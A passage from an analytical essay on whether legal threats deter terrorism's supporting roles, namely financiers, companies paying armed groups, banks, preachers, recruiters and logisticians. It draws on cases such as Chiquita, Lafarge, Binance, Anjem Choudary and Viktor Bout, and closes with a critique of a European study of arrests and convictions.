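Kuwait was slower still. The Treasury listed three Kuwaitis as supporters of al-Qaeda and other groups, and the United Nations did the same 13 months later. In 2014 another Treasury official, David Cohen, still called Kuwait and Qatar permissive places for terrorist financing, this time because of donations to extremists in Syria. Some Gulf financiers had family or tribal ties to the people who would have had to punish them.

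Levey told the Senate in 2008 that the reluctance of some governments to hold financiers publicly accountable undermined the deterrent effect. This seriously qualifies his own claim that financiers can be deterred. A financier has more to lose than a suicide attacker, but he also has more connections, and some of them may be in the government responsible for deterring him.

### Cheap attacks and expensive networks

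Some critics think threatening financiers would achieve little even if it worked. The political scientist Ibrahim Warde argued in his book *The Price of Fear* that the hunt for terrorist money was mostly political theater that ruined innocent people and hampered trade. In the 2017 article *The Problem With the War on Terrorist Financing*, Neumann called the campaign a failure. Governments had frozen less than $60 million of terrorist assets worldwide by 2015, when the Islamic State alone had a budget of up to $1.7 billion.

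Neumann's main point about attacks is that they cost very little. He cites a Norwegian study which found that more than 90 percent of jihadist cells in Europe between 1994 and 2013 raised at least some of their own money, typically through savings, welfare payments, loans or petty crime. The men who attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015 took out fraudulent loans, sold counterfeit sneakers and dealt drugs. One of them had received $20,000 from a preacher in Yemen years earlier, but had probably spent it before the planning began.

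Matthew Levitt, a former Treasury intelligence official, had already answered Warde in the Washington Institute's *Why Following the Money Leads to Terrorists* (2008). He agreed that attacks are cheap but said that maintaining a network is not, because it has to pay for recruitment, training, travel, planning and bribes to officials. Roth and colleagues' figures support him for al-Qaeda, while Neumann's figures support the critics for other cases.

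| What the money paid for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| The truck used to kill 86 people in Nice, 2016 | $300 |
| Bombings of two American embassies, 1998 | $10,000 |
| The September 11 attacks | $400,000 to $500,000 |
| Al-Qaeda for one year before September 11 | $30 million |
| The Islamic State for one year, 2014 | $1.9 billion |

The September 11 attacks cost less than 2 percent of what al-Qaeda raised in a year. Most of the rest went to the Taliban, who sheltered the group, and to camps, alliances and the families of fighters. If donors had withheld half their money, al-Qaeda could still have paid for the hijackers' flight lessons, but it might have had much more trouble paying the Taliban for the refuge where it selected and trained them.

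The same reasoning does not work for the Islamic State. Neumann reports that about 90 percent of its 2014 budget came from the territory it had just seized, through looting, taxes, fines and oil. People who pay taxes to an armed group that governs their town are not financiers in Levey's sense, and they fear that group far more than the US Treasury. An American air strike on a cash depot in January 2016 deterred no one, but according to Neumann's 2018 speech *Beyond Banking*, it destroyed about $50 million, nearly as much as 15 years of freezes and confiscations.

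In a Washington Institute reply to the 2017 article, Levitt and Katherine Bauer disputed how Neumann measured success. They argued that sanctions are meant to disrupt networks and to discourage rich sympathizers with business interests, and that financial records helped the military find those cash depots. Both sides can be right, because bank data can help find people and money, including a warehouse to bomb, whether or not a merchant in Kuwait is afraid to give.

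The two uses can conflict. *Testimony of Stuart Levey* (2006) describes a program that searched records of international bank transfers for terrorist suspects. It had helped investigators catch Hambali, who planned the 2002 Bali bombing. Such a program works only if suspects keep using banks. A threat that scares them into carrying cash makes their work slower and riskier, but it also leaves investigators without transfer records to search.

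Groups that lose donors may also find other income. Barrett thought donors' caution had pushed groups toward kidnapping, robbery and extortion. Al-Qaeda's North African branch kidnapped foreigners for ransom, while al-Shabaab in Somalia taxed businessmen, collected tolls and ran the port of Kismayo. Barrett thought small cells in Western countries could not replace donors in this way and that their capacity for mass killing had suffered seriously. But he attributed the decline in terrorism that he saw in 2012 mostly to other causes, such as the loss of public sympathy. In 2014 the Islamic State had a larger budget than any earlier terrorist group.

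### Companies that paid armed groups

Companies have also financed terrorists, usually for commercial reasons. For example, an armed group that controls the road to a plantation or factory may demand payment. The managers can pay, close the business or risk an attack on their workers. These companies have no commitment to the cause and have profits and reputations to protect, so they should be the easiest financiers to deter.

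Chiquita, the American banana company, paid the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, a right-wing paramilitary army, about $1.7 million between 1997 and 2004. The United States designated the group a terrorist organization in September 2001. Chiquita's outside lawyers told it to stop in early 2003, and that April the company reported the payments to the Justice Department, but it kept paying until February 2004. In 2007 it pleaded guilty and accepted a $25 million fine. Prosecutors calculated that its Colombian subsidiary had earned about $49 million between the designation and the end of the payments.

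A fine of about half the profits is a poor deterrent, even if the company is certain to be caught. Chiquita said it had paid to protect its employees, which may be true, but a company in that position can also leave, as Chiquita did when it sold the subsidiary in 2004.

Lafarge, a French cement maker, paid nearly $6 million to the Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, in 2013 and 2014. The payments kept its plant in northern Syria open while competitors had trouble operating. In 2022, Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in a New York federal court to conspiring to give material support to terrorists. They agreed to pay $778 million, about eleven times the $70 million in sales the arrangement had produced. In late 2025, the company and eight individuals, including its former chief executive, went on trial in Paris for financing terrorism.

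Lafarge's penalty was large enough to affect another company's decision about making similar payments, but it came eight years after Lafarge's payments ended. A manager who wants to keep a plant running this quarter may not think much about a fine his successors will pay. The role-by-role argument implies that a government should threaten the person who decides to pay. American prosecutors charged no Chiquita executives, but Colombia did, and in July 2025 a court there sentenced seven former company officials to more than 11 years in prison. A year earlier, a Florida jury had ordered Chiquita to pay $38 million to the families of eight men whom the paramilitaries killed.

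Neither case shows that the law made a company stop paying while it kept operating in the area. Chiquita kept paying for almost a year after reporting itself, then sold its business there. Lafarge left its plant in September 2014, when the Islamic State overran it. Companies that refused to pay, or never invested in such places because of the legal risk, do not appear in court records, so judging by prosecutions alone would underestimate any deterrent effect the law has.

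### Banks

Banks seldom choose to fund terrorism. They process payments for customers and may fail to notice, or prefer not to notice, what some of those customers are doing. After September 11, governments made banks responsible for detecting and reporting suspicious customers. RUSI, a British defense research institute, describes this as putting banks on the front line.

Banks were badly placed to detect terrorist financing. Roth and colleagues concluded that no bank should have reported the September 11 hijackers, even with hindsight, because their transactions looked like those of foreign students. Drug traffickers have to hide large amounts of cash, which leaves patterns that banks can learn to recognize, but terrorists move small sums for ordinary purposes, and attempts to build a financial profile of them had failed.

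Arab Bank, based in Jordan, had customers connected to Hamas and handled transfers that included payments to attackers' families. American regulators found serious weaknesses in the controls at its New York branch, and in 2005 they fined it $24 million and made it give up most of its banking business there. Victims of attacks in Israel also sued. In 2014 a Brooklyn jury found the bank liable for supporting Hamas attacks, the first such verdict against a bank under American anti-terrorism law. The bank denied wrongdoing and settled with the plaintiffs in 2015 for an undisclosed amount. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2018 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but the settlement ended the case.

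Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. The Treasury said Binance had failed to report over 100,000 suspicious transactions, some of them involving Hamas, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The company's penalty remains one of the largest in American corporate history, but other executives can infer from the pardon that personal punishment may be negotiable.

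Threats do influence banks. Levey told the Senate that banks around the world were voluntarily doing more than the law required to cut off risky customers, and he regarded this as a success. Treasury had planned for this. According to the Milken Institute's *Casualties of War*, Treasury officials expected banks to close suspicious accounts to avoid fines and damage to their reputations.

Banks often can't tell which accounts are suspicious. Suppose a bank earns $10,000 a year from the account of a small company that sends money to Somalia, and sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the account will lead to a $1 billion penalty. The expected loss is $100,000, ten times what the account earns in a year, so the bank closes it. The customer is almost certainly innocent, but proving it would cost more than $10,000.

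Banks have behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Neumann says they closed the accounts of refugees, of charities working in war zones and of Western citizens with family in countries such as Afghanistan and Somalia. The last American bank offering cash transfers to Somalia stopped in early 2015, and by 2017 practically no Western bank offered them, though 40 percent of Somalia's population depended on money from abroad. Much of this business moved to informal money-transfer networks, known in the Muslim world as hawala, which keep few records.

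The threat to banks was strong but poorly designed as a deterrent. Banks could not keep serving a poor and dangerous country and be confident of avoiding punishment, so many of them left.

### Civil suits

Companies and banks also risk private lawsuits. American victims of international terrorism can sue for three times their losses, and since 2016 they have been able to sue those who knowingly gave substantial help to an attack by a listed group.

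The Supreme Court narrowed this threat in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, and the man's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that knowing some of their users were terrorists did not make the companies liable, since they had offered the same service to everyone and the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

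After the ruling, a general-purpose service no longer has to fear paying for every crime a user commits, so it has a reason to stay in a market it might otherwise leave. It is also under less pressure to look for terrorists among its users. The ruling does not protect a firm that deliberately helps them. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed victims of Hamas's October 2023 attack to continue with a claim against Binance.

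### What happened to lawful charities

Charities have suffered much of the harm from frightening donors. The Treasury froze the assets of two Illinois organizations, the Global Relief Foundation and the Benevolence International Foundation, while it was still investigating them, and kept them frozen for 10 or 11 months before formally listing them. The FBI had long suspected both of sending money to militants, but they also provided real humanitarian aid, and both closed. Benevolence had collected more than $15 million in donations between 1995 and 2000.

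The government never charged Global Relief or its staff with a crime, though it deported one of its main fund-raisers. Benevolence's leader was convicted of an offense unrelated to terrorism, and Roth and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether the charity had funded al-Qaeda. The case against the Holy Land Foundation, then the largest Muslim charity in the United States, was stronger. An earlier trial ended without a verdict on most charges, but in 2008 a jury convicted the foundation's leaders of supporting Hamas. Two of them received 65-year prison sentences.

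Roth and colleagues also report that donations fell at charities that investigators had identified as likely channels for terrorist money. This may be the clearest sign that donors responded to the risk. But the drop could have come from donors who wanted to arm fighters or from donors who wanted to feed refugees and were afraid of giving to the wrong organization. The second group is probably easier to deter, because they can give to a local hospital instead.

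Muslims have a religious duty, zakat, to give part of their wealth to those in need. Representative Sue Kelly, who chaired the 2005 House hearing, warned that Muslims often took American complaints about their charities as disrespect for this obligation. If so, the campaign may have eroded some of the goodwill the government needed among people who could have reported real financiers.

Governments have tried to repair some of the damage. In December 2022 the United Nations Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and the United States changed its own rules to match. An aid group that pays a toll or a local tax in territory held by a listed group now has better legal protection, but its bank may still decide that the account isn't worth keeping.

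### The threat in 2025

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviewed terrorist financing methods in July 2025. It found that terrorists still rely heavily on cash and hawala but increasingly combine them with mobile payments, online crowdfunding and cryptocurrency, and that 69 percent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing. In most of the world, then, financiers have good reason to think that nobody will carry out the legal threat against them.

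In February 2025 the US State Department extended the threat of prosecution to more people by listing eight Latin American criminal organizations, six of them Mexican cartels, as terrorist groups. Anyone who knowingly pays a listed cartel can now be prosecuted for material support, which could include a farmer or trucking company paying extortion. Lawyers warned businesses in Mexico of this risk. President Claudia Sheinbaum objected that the United States must not use the listing as an excuse to violate Mexican sovereignty. Cartels earn most of their money by selling drugs, so they have few donors to deter. The threat falls mainly on businesses in Chiquita's position and on banks, which may find it simpler to leave the affected markets.

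That September, President Trump turned to the alleged funders of political violence inside the United States. He declared antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organization, although American law has no procedure for listing a purely domestic group. He then issued a memorandum directing the FBI's terrorism task forces, the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate people and organizations that finance political violence. The American Civil Liberties Union and many nonprofits objected that the government could use these powers against lawful opponents.

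Their objection is about free speech, but it also bears on whether the threat can deter violence. A foundation can stop paying for violence if it knows what the government counts as doing so. If it suspects that officials are targeting it for its politics, it cannot protect itself by ending illegal activity, and it may stop funding lawful protest instead.

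## Can recruiters, clerics and logisticians be deterred?

Kroenig and Pavel thought that radical clerics and logisticians, like financiers, value their lives and possessions enough to be deterred by "simple threats of imprisonment or death" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus). Few of these people are as rich as a Gulf donor, but most have something to lose. A preacher has a following and usually a country he wants to keep living in. A recruiter has his freedom and his standing among his friends. Someone who sells false passports often does it for the money and doesn't want to go to prison for a customer's cause.

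Prison is a less reliable deterrent for a preacher than for a forger. Followers often admire a man who has suffered for his beliefs, so a prison term may raise his standing.

### Britain's glorification offence

In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's public transport. The British government responded partly by targeting preachers, and the Terrorism Act 2006 created an offence of encouraging terrorism. It covers statements that glorify terrorist acts, if the audience could reasonably conclude that they should imitate them. Prosecutors do not have to show that a statement encouraged anyone, and a speaker who did not intend to encourage violence can be guilty if he was reckless. Ellen Parker writes in a law journal article that the House of Lords twice rejected the glorification provisions before Parliament passed the Act in March 2006, with a maximum sentence of seven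 years. Parliament raised the maximum to 15 years in 2019.

Kroenig argued that the law had deterred some radical clerics from preaching incendiary sermons. START (2012) reviewed his claim in a survey of ways to influence violent groups and called his evidence anecdotal. A proper test would compare what the same preachers said, in public and in private, before and after 2006. Without that comparison, the best available check is what the most prominent preachers did afterward.

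Jayasekera (2005) reported in Index on Censorship that Britain's top legal officials met that August to discuss how they might prosecute three of them. One was Omar Bakri Mohammed, who had founded the radical group al-Muhajiroun and described the September 11 hijackers as the "magnificent 19". Bakri went to Lebanon the same month, before the new offence existed, and the government barred him from returning. Two years later he said that he was still in regular contact with his followers over the internet, according to Reuters' *Radical Muslim cleric says he stopped UK violence*. He also claimed, with an obvious interest in doing so, that he had kept young men out of trouble by channeling their anger into demonstrations, and that violent jihadists had filled the gap he left. Exile put him beyond the reach of British prosecutors but did not stop him from speaking to his followers.

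Another of the three, Abu Izzadeen, went to prison in 2008 for speeches he had made in 2004. Prosecutors had to rely on older laws because the speeches predated the glorification offence. They had also used older laws against Abu Hamza al-Masri, the best-known preacher in London, whom a jury convicted of soliciting murder in February 2006. Ekaratne (2010) argued in *Redundant Restriction* that the glorification offence was unnecessary because older laws could already be used in such cases. If so, it could have added to deterrence only by making preachers more aware of a risk they already faced, or by covering vaguer statements than the older laws did.

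Anjem Choudary, a former solicitor who had set up al-Muhajiroun with Bakri, stayed in Britain. The government banned the group's successors one after another, and he kept campaigning under new names. In 2018 Neil Basu, a senior counter-terrorism police officer, told Parliament that prosecuting Choudary had been immensely difficult. Bloomberg's *Terrorist Radicalization ‘Biggest Scourge’ in U.K., Police Official Says* notes that Choudary had avoided jail for more than ten years.

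Choudary may well have chosen his words more carefully because of the 2006 law, which would be a kind of deterrence. But his network remained dangerous. The Counter Extremism Project, an American campaign group, links it to a plan to blow up an army reserve base with a toy car full of explosives and to the London Bridge attack of 2017. A preacher can stop giving incendiary sermons and still introduce young men to people who will radicalize them in private. Kroenig judged the law by sermons, and by that standard such a case looks like a success.

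Choudary became less careful in 2014, when the Islamic State declared a caliphate and he endorsed it. A jury convicted him in 2016 of inviting support for a banned organization. At sentencing, Holroyde (2016), in *R v Anjem Choudary and Mohammed Rahman*, told him that he was free to hold and express his personal views but that Parliament had made inviting such support a crime. That crime dates from the Terrorism Act 2000, so even in this case prosecutors did not need the glorification offence.

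Choudary was sentenced to five and a half years and left prison in October 2018 under strict conditions, including a ban on public speaking. After the conditions expired in July 2021, he lectured online to the Islamic Thinkers Society, a New York group that prosecutors said was al-Muhajiroun under another name. He also led al-Muhajiroun while Bakri was in jail in Lebanon, which Jewish News' *Anjem Choudary jailed for at least 28 years for terrorism offences* calls a "caretaker role". In *R v Anjem Choudary & Khaled Hussein*, Wall (2024) sentenced him for directing a terrorist organization and encouraging support for it. He will be at least 85 when he can leave prison.

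Prison did not deter Choudary from going back to al-Muhajiroun. Close supervision kept him off public platforms by making it hard to preach without being caught, but he resumed preaching when the supervision ended. The 2024 sentence incapacitates him and may frighten other preachers who had watched him stay free for so long.

Human Rights Watch objected that there was little or no evidence that criminalizing such speech would deter terrorism, and strong evidence that it would make people censor themselves. Self-censorship is plausible because a lecturer who wants to discuss whether armed resistance is ever justified has less reason to risk prison than Choudary had, and can choose another subject.

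### Clerics who recanted in prison

Some jailed clerics publicly withdrew their support for violence, which went much further than speaking carefully. The best-known cases are from Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Libya. In each case, the state wanted the cleric's help in discouraging others. It had no need to deter him from preaching to crowds, because he was already in custody.

After al-Qaeda bombed housing compounds in Riyadh in May 2003, Saudi police arrested Ali al-Khudair, Nasir al-Fahd and Ahmad al-Khalidi. The three clerics had urged Saudis not to help the authorities find wanted militants, and al-Fahd had written a ruling that permitted using weapons of mass destruction against the United States. That November and December, each appeared on state television, withdrew his rulings and condemned the bombings.

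They had spent about six months in custody and the government controlled their release, so pressure alone could explain what they said. Militants dismissed the broadcasts as forced. The men may also have been shaken by another bombing in Riyadh, which killed mostly Arabs and Muslims days before the first broadcast. In 2015 supporters of the Islamic State circulated a letter in which al-Fahd, still in prison, pledged allegiance to the group. If the letter is genuine, he either never changed his mind or later changed it back.

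The Egyptian case is harder to attribute to pressure. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, known as Dr. Fadl, led Egyptian Islamic Jihad before Zawahiri did, and al-Qaeda's training camps used his writings as textbooks. Yemen arrested him after September 11 and later handed him to Egypt, where he had a life sentence to serve. In November 2007, two newspapers serialized a new book in which he argued that Islamic law forbids most of what al-Qaeda does, including killing civilians because of their nationality.

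The Egyptian authorities could threaten al-Sharif with a great deal and offer him some comforts. Lawrence Wright, who wrote about the book in the *New Yorker* in 2008, reported that al-Sharif had a private room with a kitchen and a television. Prison may explain why he wrote when he did and why the state let him publish, but it does not explain his quarrel with Zawahiri. He had broken with Zawahiri in the early 1990s, years before his arrest, and had accused him of tampering with one of al-Sharif's books.

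Zawahiri mocked al-Sharif's book, asking whether Egyptian prison cells now had fax machines and whether these ran on the same line as the electric-shock equipment. He then wrote a reply of about 200 pages, so he evidently feared that some readers would take al-Sharif seriously. But the reply is only weak evidence that any follower gave up violence.

The Libyan Islamic Fighting Group had tried to overthrow Qaddafi in the 1990s, and by the mid-2000s most of its leaders were in a Tripoli prison. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam opened talks with them through intermediaries, including Noman Benotman, a former member living in London. In 2009 the leaders published a book of more than 400 pages that rejected armed revolt against Muslim rulers and set limits on jihad. Libya released the three most senior leaders in March 2010, along with about 200 other prisoners.

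The bargain offered the men release and threatened them with continued imprisonment. Unlike in the other two cases, later events tested what the men would do once free. In February 2011, less than a year after their release, Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and former members of the group took up arms again despite the promise not to fight the ruler. One of the three leaders, Abdelhakim Belhaj, commanded rebel forces in Tripoli when the city fell that August.

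But the leaders kept to other parts of the book. They rejected the merger with al-Qaeda that some of their former comrades abroad had announced in 2007, and after Qaddafi's fall Belhaj founded a political party and ran in an election. They may have believed what they wrote about al-Qaeda all along, since their war had always been against Qaddafi. They had the least reason to believe the part they didn't keep to, which was the part the regime most wanted.

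A follower who hears a prisoner recant can't tell whether the prisoner means it, and jihadists commonly hold that a captive's words carry no authority. The same words are more persuasive from someone who is free. Benotman was a free man in London when he publicly urged Zawahiri in 2007 to stop al-Qaeda's attacks. That same year, Salman al-Awda, a popular Saudi cleric whom bin Laden had once admired, went on television and asked bin Laden how much blood had been spilled.

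Al-Awda's later history is discouraging for any state that wants to bargain with clerics. Saudi Arabia arrested him in 2017, reportedly after he welcomed signs of a reconciliation with Qatar, and prosecutors sought the death penalty. A Saudi preacher who had watched al-Awda's career would have learned that denouncing bin Laden did not protect him.

### Recruiters

Recruiters also rely on their influence over young men, but they usually work in private, and many are friends or relatives of the people they recruit. States have threatened them with prison and tried to cut them off from their audience by removing their accounts. If recruitment then falls in one place, it may have stopped or moved, and research offers little help in telling which. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a map of the available evaluations, lists 70 studies.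 Of these, 58 cover policing, few cover courts or prisons, and only one measures whether activity shifted elsewhere or benefits spread.

Belgium arrested Fouad Belkacem too late to keep many of his followers from going to Syria. Belkacem led Sharia4Belgium, a group modeled on Choudary's, which preached in the streets of Antwerp and drew in dozens of young men. Police arrested him in June 2012, and the followers left over the following months. He had already spent two years preparing them, so they needed only a travel route and a contact. When a court sentenced him in 2015 to 12 years for leading a terrorist organization, most of his 45 co-defendants were absent, either fighting in Syria or presumed dead there.

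Minneapolis had a similar experience. Starting in 2007, about 20 young Somali Americans left the city to join al-Shabaab. After an FBI investigation, a judge sentenced one of their helpers, a mosque janitor, to 20 years in prison in 2013. Within a year, a group of friends in the city was trying to reach the Islamic State, and nine of them were eventually sentenced. Fewer people were leaving for Somalia, but recruitment had partly shifted to the Islamic State. The second group relied much more on one another than on an older recruiter, so there was no obvious person the janitor's sentence could have deterred.

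A first prison sentence did not deter Abdullah el-Faisal, a Jamaican preacher. A British court jailed him in 2003 for soliciting murder, and Britain deported him in 2007. From Jamaica he preached online to a larger audience than he had had in London, until an undercover New York police officer posed as someone who wanted to join the Islamic State and asked for his help. A Manhattan jury convicted him in 2023, and he received 18 years. The case may worry other recruiters more than a longer sentence would, because recruiters have to trust strangers, any of whom could be a police officer. The same fear made some Gulf donors ask fund-raisers for proof of identity.

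Suspending a recruiter's account does him almost no personal harm, but it reduces the number of people he can reach. If he gives up for that reason, it is deterrence by denial. Twitter suspended about 360,000 accounts for promoting terrorism between the middle of 2015 and August 2016. J. M. Berger and Heather Perez followed English-speaking supporters of the Islamic State during part of that period. Users who kept returning under new names had far fewer followers each time and did not win them back.

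Many supporters moved from Twitter to Telegram, a messaging service that was slower to remove them. The move also made recruiters harder to find. A curious teenager could come across one by accident on Twitter, but on Telegram he generally needed a link from someone already inside. In November 2019, Telegram and Europol, the European Union's police agency, removed a large part of the network there as well. Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter found that supporters' channels were much shorter-lived after that, and that their attempts to settle on other platforms mostly failed.

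These studies measure followers, posts and channels, but not how many people joined. An American general said in April 2016 that the number of foreigners arriving to fight for the Islamic State had dropped from as many as 2,000 a month to about 200. By then Turkey had tightened its border and the group was losing territory, so volunteers had less chance of getting in and less reason to go. Twitter's suspensions may have contributed, but nobody can say how much.

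Recruitment for attacks at home has also revived despite earlier removals. Neumann counted 58 suspects in Islamic State plots and attacks, mostly in Europe, in the months after October 2023, and 38 of them were teenagers. Many had found recruitment material on TikTok and similar services, then moved to private chats. Threats against recruiters cannot stop existing recordings from attracting attackers. A drone strike in 2011 killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher who recruited for al-Qaeda in Yemen, but his recorded sermons went on attracting new attackers for years, and YouTube did not remove most of the sermons until 2017.

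### Material support

The United States threatens logisticians mainly through two laws against material support. The definition covers money, lodging, transport, false documents, communications equipment, training and expert advice, as well as weapons and explosives. It exempts only medicine and religious materials.

The two laws require different states of mind. The first, from 1994, requires a supplier to know or intend that his help will go toward a terrorist crime. The second, from 1996, requires him to know only that the recipient is on the government's list of foreign terrorist organizations, or that it engages in terrorism. He doesn't have to know of any plot or want one to succeed. The second law carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result.

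The second law removes the hardest part of a prosecutor's job, which is linking a supporter's help to a particular attack. A forger might supply 30 passports, of which one helps an attacker, and a court might never learn which one. The court can still convict him if he knew who his customer was. In terms of Trager and Zagorcheva's inequality, the law raises the chance of punishment at an early stage, when the attack is still unlikely to succeed.

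Prosecution can reach very small acts. Syed Hashmi, an American student in London who had belonged to al-Muhajiroun, let an acquaintance named Mohammed Junaid Babar stay in his apartment with luggage full of ponchos and waterproof socks meant for al-Qaeda. Hashmi pleaded guilty in 2010 and received 15 years. Babar, who delivered the gear and had helped set up a training camp that the leader of the London bombers attended, cooperated with prosecutors and served less than five years. The threat of a long sentence had turned a logistician into a witness, which helped the government more than merely deterring him from delivering the gear would have.

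In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could make it a crime to train a listed group even in peaceful methods. An American human rights group that opposed violence wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which was on the list and fighting the Turkish government, how to settle disputes through international law and petition the United Nations. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's other resources for violence, lends it legitimacy, and strains American relations with allies the group is attacking. People could still praise the group or argue its case, but only independently of it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw no good evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them carry out attacks.

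The ruling clearly deters peacemakers. Former president Jimmy Carter, whose organization monitored elections and mediated in conflicts, said the law threatened its work. Peacemakers are easy to deter because they obey the law and can spend their time on another conflict. The ruling's effect on forgers and smugglers, whom the law already covered, is much less clear.

### Forgers, landlords and arms dealers

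A law on terrorism can deter a supplier only if he suspects that he is dealing with terrorists. The men who killed 130 people in the Paris attacks of November 2015 used false Belgian identity cards from a Brussels workshop that mostly served illegal migrants. Farid Kharkhach, who had passed on some of the orders, stood trial with 19 others accused of helping the attackers. The court accepted that he had not known what the cards were for. It convicted him of ordinary criminal conspiracy and sentenced him to two years in prison, while the only surviving member of the attack team received life without parole.

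Jawad Bendaoud, who rented out a squalid apartment near Paris, took in two of the attackers while the police were searching for them. One court acquitted him because it was not convinced that he knew who they were. An appeals court disagreed in 2019 and sentenced him to four years in prison. He was a small-time criminal who asked few questions of customers with cash. Heavier sentences for knowingly helping terrorists might make such a person ask even fewer, since ignorance is his defense. Threatening to punish him for failing to ask could work better, but he might then refuse every foreigner, a problem like the one banks had with Somali customers.

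Viktor Bout, a Russian arms dealer, had supplied weapons to wars across Africa for years when American agents posing as Colombian guerrillas met him in Bangkok in 2008. They asked for anti-aircraft missiles to use against American pilots, and he agreed to supply them. A New York jury convicted him on charges that included conspiring to give material support to terrorists, and he was sentenced to 25 years. In December 2022 the United States exchanged him for Brittney Griner, a basketball player whom Russia had jailed. Less than two years later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was trying to arrange small-arms sales to the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, which Russia denied. Prison kept him out of the trade for 14 years but, if the report is right, did not deter him from returning. His early release may also encourage other dealers who have a powerful government behind them.

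Bomb-makers are the most committed of the logisticians, and states have mostly tried to kill or capture them. In January 1996 Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's leading bomb-maker, with explosives hidden in a cell phone. Within two months a series of suicide bombings killed about 60 people in Israel. Ayyash had trained others, and his death did not stop them from making bombs.

### The campaign against roadside bombs

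The largest effort against logisticians was the American military's campaign against improvised bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, which spent money on detecting bombs, training soldiers, and "attacking the network," its term for using intelligence to find the people who financed, supplied, built and planted the bombs.

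Congress gave the organization more than $18 billion in its first six years. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the organization still had no goals to measure its results against, and that the Pentagon had no complete list of its programs against these bombs. Bomb attacks fell steeply in Iraq after 2007, but so did most other violence, because more American troops had arrived and many Sunni tribes had changed sides. In Afghanistan, bomb incidents kept rising, to more than 16,000 in 2011. We can't tell from either trend whether any bomb-maker or supplier stopped out of fear.

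The supply of explosives is a clearer test, because one supplier had a lawful business to lose. Most bombs in Afghanistan contained homemade explosive, and insurgents made much of it from fertilizer from a single Pakistani company. American officials and members of Congress pressed the company for years. It was a large firm with foreign customers and a reputation to protect, and it eventually restricted sales near the Afghan border, much as the theory predicts. The bomb-makers then turned increasingly to potassium chlorate, a chemical that match factories use.

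Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, found a similar supply chain behind the Islamic State's bombs. In 2016 it linked more than 700 components to 51 companies in 20 countries. Most had sold ordinary goods such as fertilizer, wire and phones to regional traders, who resold them. The manufacturers have good reason to avoid a terrorism case, but they would need to know what happens to their goods two or three sales later. A trader in a border town may know, but he has fewer other customers if he refuses a sale.

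### Arrests and convictions across Europe

Individual cases may be exceptions, so we also need to know whether law enforcement reduces terrorism in general. The most ambitious attempt to find out is *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023), which Sin cited. It uses figures for 28 European Union member states from 2006 to 2021, mostly from Europol's annual terrorism reports. These reports list completed, failed and foiled attacks, arrests, court results and average sentences.

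Their main statistical model predicts a country's terrorism in one year from its terrorism the year before and from four measures of law enforcement:

- arrests per attack
- people charged per arrest
- convictions per person charged
- average sentence in years

Wolfowicz and colleagues checked their results with a second set of models that used simple counts of attacks. In these models, more arrests and more convictions were followed by less terrorism the next year, while more charges were followed by slightly more. Longer sentences did not reduce terrorism and may have increased it. The effects were small. A 1 percent rise in the arrest rate went with a fall of 0.017 percent in the terrorism rate, so a country that doubled its arrest rate could expect a fall of only 1 or 2 percent. A 1 percent rise in the conviction rate went with a fall of about 0.09 percent.

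The data do not support these findings. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce the results from the published files and found serious errors.

The most serious problem is with the measure of terrorism. Wolfowicz and colleagues said they had transformed each country's attack rate with a formula that resembles a logarithm but leaves zero as zero. In 305 of the 420 observations behind the main model, a country had no attacks, so the measure should have been zero in all of them. Instead it took 292 different positive values. Across the whole dataset, the measure tended to be slightly lower where there were more attacks, so a fall in it does not show that terrorism fell.

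The files also contain zeros where information was missing. If a country had sentenced nobody for terrorism, they list its average sentence as zero years, as if terrorism there went unpunished. They show zero attacks and arrests for Britain in 2021 because Europol's figures no longer included it after it left the European Union, but British police arrested 169 people for terrorism offences that year. Countries without terrorism usually have no terrorism convictions, so these false zeros make punishment and attacks appear more closely connected than they are.

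Fitzgerald reproduced a version of the main model in two ways, and every estimate was at least 77.7 percent smaller than the published one. He then removed the false zeros, which left 180 observations, and used the actual attack rate. After he corrected for testing four effects at once, none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The original study therefore gives no good reason to think that arrests deter, or to prefer more arrests over longer sentences, although this does not prove that arrests fail to deter.

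Even with perfect data, national totals could not show which roles respond to threats. If the police arrested ten recruiters one year and ten people who had shared a video the next, the two years would look the same in the model. Nor could the model separate deterrence from incapacitation. The arrest rate is also a poor measure of an attacker's chance of being caught, because it divides all terrorism arrests by the number of attacks. In Belgium in 2018, there were 166 arrests for every attack.

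Other recent research has the same limits. *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* reports that terrorism fell when Israel imprisoned more people, based on monthly data from 2009 to 2023. This may be only because prisoners couldn't carry out attacks, not because others were deterred. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) finds that arrests had different effects in Canada and Sweden, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

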